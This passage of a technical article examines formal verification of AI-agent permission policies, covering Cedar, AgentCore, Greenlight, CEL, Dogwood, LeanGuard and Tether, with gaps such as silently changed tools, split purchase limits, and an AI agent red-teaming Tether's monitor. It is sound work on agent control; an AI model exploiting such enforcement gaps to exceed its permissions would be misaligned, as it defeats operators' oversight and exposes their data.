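OpenShell would still use Landlock and seccomp after moving to Cedar. Neither can evaluate Cedar, so OpenShell would have to translate any file and process rules for them. Raman lists the prover under "What's coming", which suggests that NVIDIA's descriptions of the existing prover may not yet apply to Cedar policies.

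The change of language is itself a translation, with the usual risks. The June prototype distinguishes ordinary wildcards from recursive ones, which continue into subfolders, as Cedar's star always does. If an old rule covers a single level of a folder, the translator has to exclude deeper paths:

```
old pattern:  /docs/*
Cedar:        path like "/docs/*" && !(path like "/docs/*/*")
```

If the translator copied the pattern without the second condition, the permission would extend to every subfolder of /docs/. A solver could detect this error. The existing prover has formulas for the old network rules and Cedar's analyzer has formulas for the new ones, so the main work would be making both use the same variables. This check would compare the two enforcement languages directly, and the operator could run it on every policy before switching.

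### AgentCore Policy: checks when a policy is attached

In AgentCore Policy, a developer can write Cedar or describe the rules in English for a language model to translate. AWS generates a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools and uses it to reject policies that refer to tools or arguments that don't exist. Cedar's analyzer then looks for conditions that make no sense, such as these two:

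```
tier == "Gold" && tier == "Platinum"     never true
quantity >= 100 || quantity < 100        always true
```

The first condition was probably meant to use "or". The second appears in a permission for bulk discounts and allows every order, whatever its size.

The analyzer runs again when someone attaches policies to a gateway. This time it examines all of them together, because two rules that each make sense can cancel out:

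```
permit  refunds under $100 for Gold customers
forbid  refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers
```

The prohibition covers every refund that the first rule permits, so Gold customers get no refunds. When the analyzer finds an error like this, the attachment fails and AWS returns a description of the problem.

These checks can find contradictions and unlimited permissions in a policy, but they have no separate statement of intent to compare the policy with. If the Reporter policy omitted the payroll prohibition by mistake, the remaining rules would pass because they contain no contradiction and neither permission is unlimited.

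Cedar's analyzer can find a mistake of that kind when it has an earlier version of the policy for comparison. In AWS's example, a policy denies bulk discounts on orders that include limited-edition products. An engineer changes this exception so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount that the old policy denied, even though the new rule is longer and may look stricter. The analyzer reports that the new policy is more permissive for discounts and equivalent for refunds.

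AWS documents this comparison as a feature of the open-source command-line tool. AWS's description of the attachment check mentions logical errors but no rule against wider access. A company that wants to stop updates that widen access should therefore run the comparison itself before attaching the new version.

Progent, a research system that applies rules to an agent's tool calls, uses a solver to check whether a policy update widens access. Such a check would find no new access if Reporter's author replaced `*@example.com` with Alice's address, but would detect that replacing it with `*` newly allows mail to Bob. Progent's check is stricter than OpenShell's four findings, which let some new access through, but it needs a trustworthy starting policy.

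The AgentCore gateway also uses Cedar when the agent asks for a list of tools, leaving out any tool that the policy would refuse regardless of the arguments. This should make the model less likely to attempt a forbidden call, and the gateway still checks every call the model makes.

### AWS Greenlight: from company documents to rules

Amazon announced Greenlight on December 1, 2026, and it is still in preview. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that Greenlight refuses access to tools and network destinations by default. A language model drafts policies from materials a team chooses, such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls.

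Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and looks for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. Like the replays of NOMOS's rules, this preview is better at revealing rules that stop normal work than rules that are too permissive.

Greenlight can install approved policies in AgentCore Gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source agent sandbox. Pogorelec doesn't mention a check that the two would allow the same requests. A company that used both would need such a check, or would at least have to test the same requests on each.

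Customers have mostly talked about future uses of Greenlight. Delta Air Lines plans to use it to verify that agents follow airline policies, and LoanLogics wants to check agents against the thousands of policies that mortgage lenders receive. AWS plans to add support for multi-agent systems. The customers' statements show interest in the service but provide no evidence about how many mistakes it catches.

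Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, attributes to AWS the stronger claim that if a policy holds in one scenario, "it can be trusted in any situation at all", so companies need to test each rule only once. This may be a loose paraphrase of AWS's position. Holding in one scenario does not prove that a policy holds in others. A solver's proof covers every request its formulas describe, but the company has to repeat the proof whenever someone changes the rules or tools involved.

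### Google's verifier for CEL

Developers use Google's verifier to check their CEL rules, and the software that evaluates the rules enforces them. The verifier can compare two versions of a rule or check whether a condition holds for every input. In an example from Google, an engineer assumes that every port number is either above 1024 or at most 80, and the verifier returns port 81 as a counterexample.

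It can also check an invariant, a requirement that has to hold whenever certain assumptions are true. Google's example concerns requests to run software on a company's servers:

```
assume:  the user is not an administrator and has no approval
require: the policy refuses the request

rule 1:  privileged software in production     allow
rule 2:  an administrator, or an approval      allow
rule 3:  anything else                         refuse
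```

The first matching rule determines the outcome, so rule 1 lets privileged software into production without approval. The verifier returns that case. An invariant can cover one important requirement without describing the whole policy, like the contracts that Microsoft's engineers write for Azure's firewalls.

The verifier reports a result as inconclusive if a possible violation depends on a custom function it can't analyze. According to Google, this keeps false alarms from stopping a release. For a rule that limits an agent, however, the developer should treat an inconclusive result as a failure, just like a solver's "unknown".

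Google also guarantees that every violation the tool reports is real. That is completeness, but confining an agent depends on soundness.

The verifier searches nested data, such as lists inside lists, only to a depth that the developer can set. Such a search normally proves nothing about data nested more deeply. This doesn't weaken the result in the port example, which has no nested data, but it might weaken results for rules about the structure of an agent's tool call.

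### Testing the claim of mathematical certainty

Google writes that formal verification establishes "mathematical certainty across the infinite spectrum of inputs", and CEL is advertised as offering proofs "across all inputs". AWS writes that organizations need mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended. According to Wheatley, AWS also describes automated reasoning as proving statements "with 100% certainty".

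A correct proof about a formula should be described as such. The claim that an agent will stay within its author's wishes is much stronger and depends on all four premises of the original argument.

No solver can prove that the source policy matches what its author wants. OpenShell depends on someone to choose the ceiling, and Google's verifier depends on a developer to write the invariants. AgentCore's checks can detect contradictions in a policy, which are good evidence of a mistake, but a consistent policy can still be wrong. Greenlight has a model draft the rules from company documents, so its users also have to judge whether the draft matches those documents.

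**Each compiled policy allows no more than the source.** AgentCore has an advantage here because its gateway evaluates the same Cedar policy that the analyzer examined, so there is no translation step that could introduce a mistake. This covers only the gateway, though. If Reporter's files are in Amazon's storage, an IAM policy also applies, and AWS's description of AgentCore includes no comparison between the two policies. In OpenShell, the documented network check uses the policy itself, while Landlock applies rules that OpenShell has translated for the kernel. A mistake in that translation could give the agent access to a folder without changing the prover's answer.

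Policy checks depend on the translator and the checker being correct. During the review of OpenShell's June prototype, a developer pointed out that the formulas wrongly treated read-only access to a WebSocket, a two-way web connection, as permission to send text. A ceiling that allowed only reading would have appeared to allow sending too, and the solver could have approved a policy that exceeded it. The developers fixed the mistake and ran 64 tests on the prover. Cedar's analyzer has stronger support, from the SymCert proofs.

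**Every action passes an enforcement point that works from a correct description.** AWS limits its claim to tool traffic that goes through the gateway. OpenShell covers more routes because the kernel's restrictions also apply to programs the agent starts. However, its network proxy may log violations without blocking them, and the June prototype didn't model every setting that affects the proxy's behavior.

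Red Hat reports that financial firms want to prove to auditors that an agent could not have accessed a particular resource. A solver's result can support part of that claim, together with the policy that was in force and evidence that the enforcer applied it. For each automatic approval, OpenShell logs who or what proposed the rule, that the prover found nothing new, and which setting allowed the gateway to approve it. An auditor can reconstruct from this record why the agent had a permission, but would still need separate evidence that the agent had no other route to the resource.

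## From an allowed request to its effects over time

A solver can prove which requests Reporter's policies allow, but their author cares about what happens afterwards. The fourth premise of the argument for confinement was that every action passes an enforcement point, which works from a correct description of it. For an email, the description has to stay correct through three stages:

| Stage | In the example | What can go wrong |
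|---|---|---|
| request checked | send /reports/q1 to alice@example.com | the gateway misreads the call |
| operation executed | the mail tool submits a message | the file or recipient changes after the check |
| effect produced | Alice receives the report | the tool also sends the text somewhere else |

The policy engine evaluates only the request. Any conclusion about the operation or its effect depends on the effect mapping, and proofs about policies take that mapping as given.

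### Tools that change without looking different

Suppose the mail tool's developer adds a spelling check that an outside company runs. The tool now sends that company the text of every message, but its name and arguments are the same as before:

```
request, old and new:   send_mail   to: alice@example.com
effects, old version:   text goes to Alice
effects, new version:   text goes to Alice and to the spelling service
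```

Each email now discloses a report to a company that Reporter's author never approved. The policies haven't changed, so every earlier proof about them still holds, and comparing the old and new lists of tools shows no change. Zhou and Zhang use the example of a tool that starts forwarding data in this way to argue that a system must reassess its permissions when a tool's behavior changes, even if its interface doesn't.

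They propose effect contracts, which state what resources an operation may access, what data it may send and to whom, and what it may change in other systems. A contract for the new mail tool might look like this:

```
send_mail(to, body)
  sends:    body to the address in "to"
  sends:    body to the spelling service
  changes:  adds a message to the sent folder
```

An enforcement point can compare every listed effect with the policy before allowing a call. It would refuse this call because the spelling service isn't an address at example.com. The author could then approve the service or choose another tool.

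Mistakes in a contract have different consequences depending on their direction:

| Contract | Confinement | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| lists exactly what the tool can do | holds | unaffected |
| omits the spelling service | fails, though every check passes | unaffected |
| lists a recipient the tool never contacts | holds | the check may refuse permitted mail |

Omitting an effect from a tool's contract is more dangerous than overstating one, because the solver can't return a missing effect as a counterexample. Overstating effects is safe in itself, but it can lead to a bad fix. If a mail tool's contract lists every address as a possible recipient, the check will refuse all mail, and a frustrated operator may respond by permitting every recipient.

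Writing an accurate contract is hard when the tool runs on someone else's servers. Zhou and Zhang suggest combining program analysis, developers' descriptions and records of past runs, and marking any uncertain effects. For services that outsiders can't inspect, they suggest running trials in a sandbox and tracking outgoing data. Trial runs can show that a contract is incomplete but can't prove that it is complete. They also can't reveal what a remote service does with data after receiving it, so that part of the guarantee depends on trusting what the provider says.

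The mapping also has to cover what comes back from a tool. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway from the data company Redpanda that checks calls and removes protected records and fields from the replies. A connector translates each exchange into the policy's terms. If the connector leaves out a field that the policy depends on, the gateway has to refuse that path or someone has to control it separately.

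They tested a simplified version with mock services. In the main comparison, protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden action took effect, in 0.2% of runs, down from 57.6%. Agents also completed fewer tasks, 60.9% compared with 79.1%. In four answers, the agent still gave an exact protected value that had never entered its context. The gateway can therefore guarantee that it removed a value from a reply, but not that the agent couldn't work out the value from other information.

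### Tying a decision to one action

An accurate effect mapping doesn't help if the system executes something other than the request it checked. Suppose the author approves emailing /reports/q1 to Alice, and someone replaces the file before the mail tool reads it. The decision was correct for the original file, but the tool sends Alice the replacement.

*Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes such mismatches for Havenlon, a security company. In one example, people approve removing member B from a group, but the policy engine evaluates a request to remove member C. The policy may allow removing C, but nobody approved it. In another example, two policies must both allow an action, but only the permissive one reaches the engine.

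Wang and colleagues propose a separate check between the decision and the execution. It confirms that the decision, the approved action, its target, the policy versions and the relevant state all belong to the same attempt. They tested it on 72 scenarios with Open Policy Agent and Cedar, which produced 144 records. Of these, 111 met expectations, but the check let the action proceed in only six of the 111, so the test provides more evidence about refusals than about normal use. A later review found that both the check and the reference program wrongly accepted a payment request with a required field missing, so their results agreed despite the error. Wang and colleagues don't claim to show that an admitted action has the intended effect outside the system.

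Other proposals link the decision to the action at different points. In SUDP, one of several proposals that Zhou and Zhang survey, a custodian executes only the operation that the user approved. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks an agent's tool calls against rules written in Lean.

| System | What it ties together |
|---|---|
| SUDP | the user's approval and a standard description of the operation |
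| AIP | delegated authority and a specific call, through a signed credential |
| ZTAC | the object that the policy allowed and the object that the operation reaches |
| LeanGuard | the user's confirmation, the exact call and the current data, for one use |

ZTAC would help with /reports/latest, the link that points to a different file each month. It finds the actual file before the decision and checks again when the operation uses it.

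The designer has to choose how much of a request an approval covers. If it covers only an email's recipient, it authorizes any content. An approval that covers irrelevant details, such as the state of unrelated files, keeps expiring, so the user has to approve the same email again. Millstone and colleagues require an approval to cover every part of the request that the policy depends on. Their released prototype stores only some of those parts, and they did not evaluate lasting approvals.

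Binding ensures that the approved operation is the one that runs. It does not control the operation's side effects, so a perfectly bound email to Alice would still pass through the spelling service.

### A limit of one, spent twice

Every action can match its approval exactly and the agents can still break a limit together. In Zhou and Zhang's split purchase, the user authorized one item, but agents A and B may each buy one:

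| Event | A's purchases | B's purchases | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A asks to buy one item | 1 | 0 | 1 | allow |
| B asks to buy one item | 1 | 1 | 2 | allow |

As with the limit of one refund per order, no policy over single requests can prevent the second purchase while leaving both agents able to buy.

One solution is to divide the allowance in advance, so that the individual limits add up to no more than the total:

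limit for A + limit for B ≤ limit for the task

With a total of one, A could have a limit of one and B a limit of zero. This is easy to check, but the task fails if only B can find the item. The alternative is a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the allowance before buying. Checking the remaining amount and reserving it must happen as one indivisible step:

```
remaining: 1
A checks and reserves:   remaining 0, A may buy
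B checks and reserves:   nothing remains, refuse
```

If reading the remaining budget and reserving from it were separate steps, two agents could both read "1 remaining" before either reserved it. *Bounded Agents*, another proposal in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps shared budgets and session histories. Its guarantee assumes that the system makes admission decisions one at a time.

Timeouts complicate the count. If A's purchase request times out, the shop may or may not have completed it. An ordinary program would retry with the same identifier so the shop could recognize the repeat. An agent might instead make a new plan and order from a different shop, which has no record of the first attempt. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend keeping the reservation until someone learns the outcome. Releasing it early could allow a second purchase, while holding it indefinitely could block the task. Revoking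 the agent's permission prevents a retry but can't cancel a request the shop already has.

LeanGuard records a reservation before the tool runs, so an agent can't repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown.

### Conditions on past events

Dogwood, which AWS released as open source in the summer of 2026, lets a policy refer to an agent's earlier actions. It extends Cedar, so every Cedar policy is also a Dogwood policy. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains how AgentCore uses it: the gateway keeps a history for each session, and a rule can look for past events in that history. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists three kinds of event:

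| Event | When the gateway records it |
|---|---|
| request | it authorizes a call |
| response | the tool finishes successfully |
| error | a policy refuses the call, or the tool fails |

Adapting one of AWS's examples gives a rule for the purchase limit:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Buy", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (n: Long).
    (count for (t: Timepoint). where
      (formerly within 24h
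        (Action::"Buy"::request{ eventResource: resource }
         && tp(t)))) == n
    && n > 1
};
```

The rule counts purchase requests from the last 24 hours, including the current one, and refuses if there is more than one. It doesn't specify an agent, so it counts requests from both A and B if they use the same gateway and session. If the first purchase fails, the rule still counts it and blocks another attempt for a day, which is the cautious choice.

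The kind of event a policy counts matters. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a case from AWS in which a policy caps transfers at $5,000 and three $2,000 requests arrive before any settles.

| Transfer | Sum of responses | Decision | Sum of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| second | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
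| third | $0 | allow | $6,000 | refuse |

A limit should count requests, but a prerequisite should usually check for a response, because a request shows only that the gateway authorized a step. If a rule allows a deletion after a backup and checks only for the backup's request, it would allow the deletion even when the backup had failed.

A policy can use Dogwood's `since` operator to limit an approval to one use, by allowing a transfer only if an approval has completed and no transfer has completed since. AWS warns that a response takes a moment to appear in the history, so a workflow should wait for each step to finish before starting one that depends on it.

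All these rules are only as reliable as the history they check. In AgentCore, a condition can cover at most the previous 24 hours of a single session. The caller supplies the session ID, so AWS says a call limit isn't a security control against a caller who controls that ID. To confine an agent, trusted software has to assign the ID and keep it the same for the whole task. When someone adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore ends the active sessions because their histories no longer match the rules. InfoQ says anyone running Dogwood needs trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage.

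The larger drawback is losing Cedar's automated analysis. According to InfoQ, Cedar's analysis tools don't support temporal conditions, and AWS created a separate language partly for that reason. Some analysis should still be possible in principle, because Dogwood turns each temporal condition into a field that Cedar reads, and a checker could treat that field as unknown. The checker could then prove that Reporter's payroll prohibition holds whatever has happened before, but it could not prove anything about the purchase limit.

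### Proving that the engine reads history correctly

LeanGuard's rules can also require that a condition held at the previous relevant event, held at some earlier point, or has held ever since a certain event. A rule can limit this check to one user, conversation or resource, so "the agent has looked up this order" doesn't match a lookup of another order. If evidence is missing or malformed, LeanGuard refuses the call.

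Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every possible history, the program's decision matches a separate definition of the rules in temporal logic. The guarantee assumes that the program receives accurate information about the environment and that every call with consequences passes through it. The proof does not show that the rules themselves are right.

LeanGuard was tested with 45 rules and five small language models on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. Without LeanGuard, agents executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbade, and with it they executed none. That is expected, because the same rules defined what counted as a violation. A language model that also judged requirements outside the rules still flagged 6.5% of conversations with LeanGuard, down from 9.7% without it. Agents that received an explanation of each refusal completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without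 LeanGuard, a difference that was not statistically significant.

On a second benchmark, the success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents in that test were only permitted to read data, and their success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The result is stronger evidence that refusing changes stops attacks than that the rules can tell good changes from bad ones.

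### Whether any sequence can reach a bad state

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) ask whether any sequence of actions that a policy allows, however long, can lead to a bad state. Their system, mainly from Google DeepMind, controls agents that run shell commands. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the kernel and holds its network traffic. From these it infers simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

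Tether also keeps a sensitivity label for every file and for the agent's context. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a status report but not the company's inventory:

| Step | Action | Label of the report afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upload the report | public | allow |
| 2 | copy the inventory over the report | sensitive | allow |
| 3 | upload the report | sensitive | refuse |

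Steps 1 and 3 are the same command, so a policy that considers each request separately would have to treat them alike. Tether's rule instead refers to the label, which stays with the data no matter how many times it is copied.

To verify a policy, its author describes a starting state and a bad state, such as "secret data is in the agent's context". The claim to prove is:

for every sequence of actions a:  not bad(state after running a under the policy)

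A proof by induction can cover infinitely many sequences of actions by showing that the starting state isn't bad and that no single allowed action can turn a good state into a bad one. For secret data, the policy blocks the agent from reading secret files or receiving secret data from the network, and no other action adds anything to the agent's context. A context that starts free of secrets therefore stays free of them after any number of allowed actions.

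A language model writes the proof and Lean checks it, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false proof. If the proof fails, the model searches for a sequence that reaches the bad state. If it finds neither a proof nor such a sequence, the question stays open. Sistla and colleagues proved seven such properties of a policy with 24 rules, including that an agent can't gain administrator rights after it has seen sensitive or untrusted data.

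These proofs cover the simple actions, but the agent runs real commands. Sistla and colleagues call the link between the two a "semantic contract", which is another effect mapping. They tested it by generating file operations with known results, carrying them out in various ways and comparing Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also had an AI agent try to get past the monitor, then fixed the gaps it found. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions. These tests don't prove that the contract always holds, so unknown gaps may remain.

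Where the mapping is uncertain, Tether errs on the side of including too much. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first.

The evaluation replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks and compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Ordinary runs blocked |
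|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgment about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether an agent has put malicious code in a file it may edit. Tether doesn't model what happens inside background processes and databases, but a stricter policy can intercept many of the other excluded runs by blocking both.

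The false alarms may also be less frequent here than in practice, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy using results from the benchmark runs. An operator's first policy for a new agent would not have been refined this way.

Tether can't yet count actions, so it can't express the purchase limit. Dogwood can express the limit but offers no proof about it. Neither can guarantee that something eventually happens, such as Reporter sending its report.

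### Comparing policies over sequences

For a policy that depends on history, the allowed set has to contain sequences of events. A policy P allows a sequence if it would allow each request in it, given everything that came before:

⟦P⟧ = { e₁ … eₙ : P allows each request eᵢ after e₁ … eᵢ₋₁ }

Equivalence and inclusion then have their usual definitions, and a counterexample is a sequence. Suppose the source policy allows one purchase request for the whole task. Four possible translations are:

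| Translation | A sequence it allows and the source refuses |
|---|---|
| each of two agents may buy one item | A buys, then B buys |
| refuse once a purchase has completed | two requests arrive before the first completes |
| refuse if there was a request in the last 24 hours | one purchase, then another two days later |
| refuse after any earlier request in the task | none |

All four translations allow a first purchase, so a checker that compared only first requests would find no difference between them. The third translation shows that events need timestamps, and that AgentCore's 24-hour window can't express a limit for a task that lasts longer.

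The comparison also assumes both policies use the same history. If a request passes through a gateway and then a sandbox, the gateway may record a purchase that the sandbox blocks. Their purchase counts will differ from then on unless they share a log.

Checking one recorded history is simple, and an enforcement point does it for every request, but checking all possible histories is much harder. If each policy tracks only a few facts, a program can explore every combination. For the purchase limit, each policy tracks whether there has been a purchase, so there are at most four combinations. With running totals or an unlimited number of accounts, there may be infinitely many.

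Dogwood's core is part of metric first-order temporal logic. The full logic includes ordinary first-order logic, which is undecidable, so no checker could compare every pair of policies written in the full logic. A smaller part may be decidable.

A checker can still get useful answers for particular policies. It can give a solver several copies of the request variables and search all sequences up to a fixed length, for example five events. This would find the three faulty translations, since two purchase requests are enough to expose each one. But if the solver finds nothing, a longer sequence could still reveal a difference.

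Induction can cover every length. For the correct translation, the argument is short:

```
relation:  if the source has counted a purchase,
           so has the translation
start:     neither has counted one, so the relation holds
step:      the translation allows a purchase only if it has counted none;
           the source has then counted none either, so it also allows it,
           and both count it
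```

The relation fails after the first request for the translation that waits for a completed purchase, because the source has counted the request and the translation hasn't. A solver can check the step much as it checks a single request. A person or a language model has to find the right relation, which is the hard part, but a bad guess only makes the check fail.

An operator who needs the purchase limit now can simplify the problem by counting purchases in one place. If the payment service accepts only one purchase per task, the agents' own limits no longer have to add up correctly, and the proof only has to cover one small counter. The operator still has to make sure the agents have no other way to pay.
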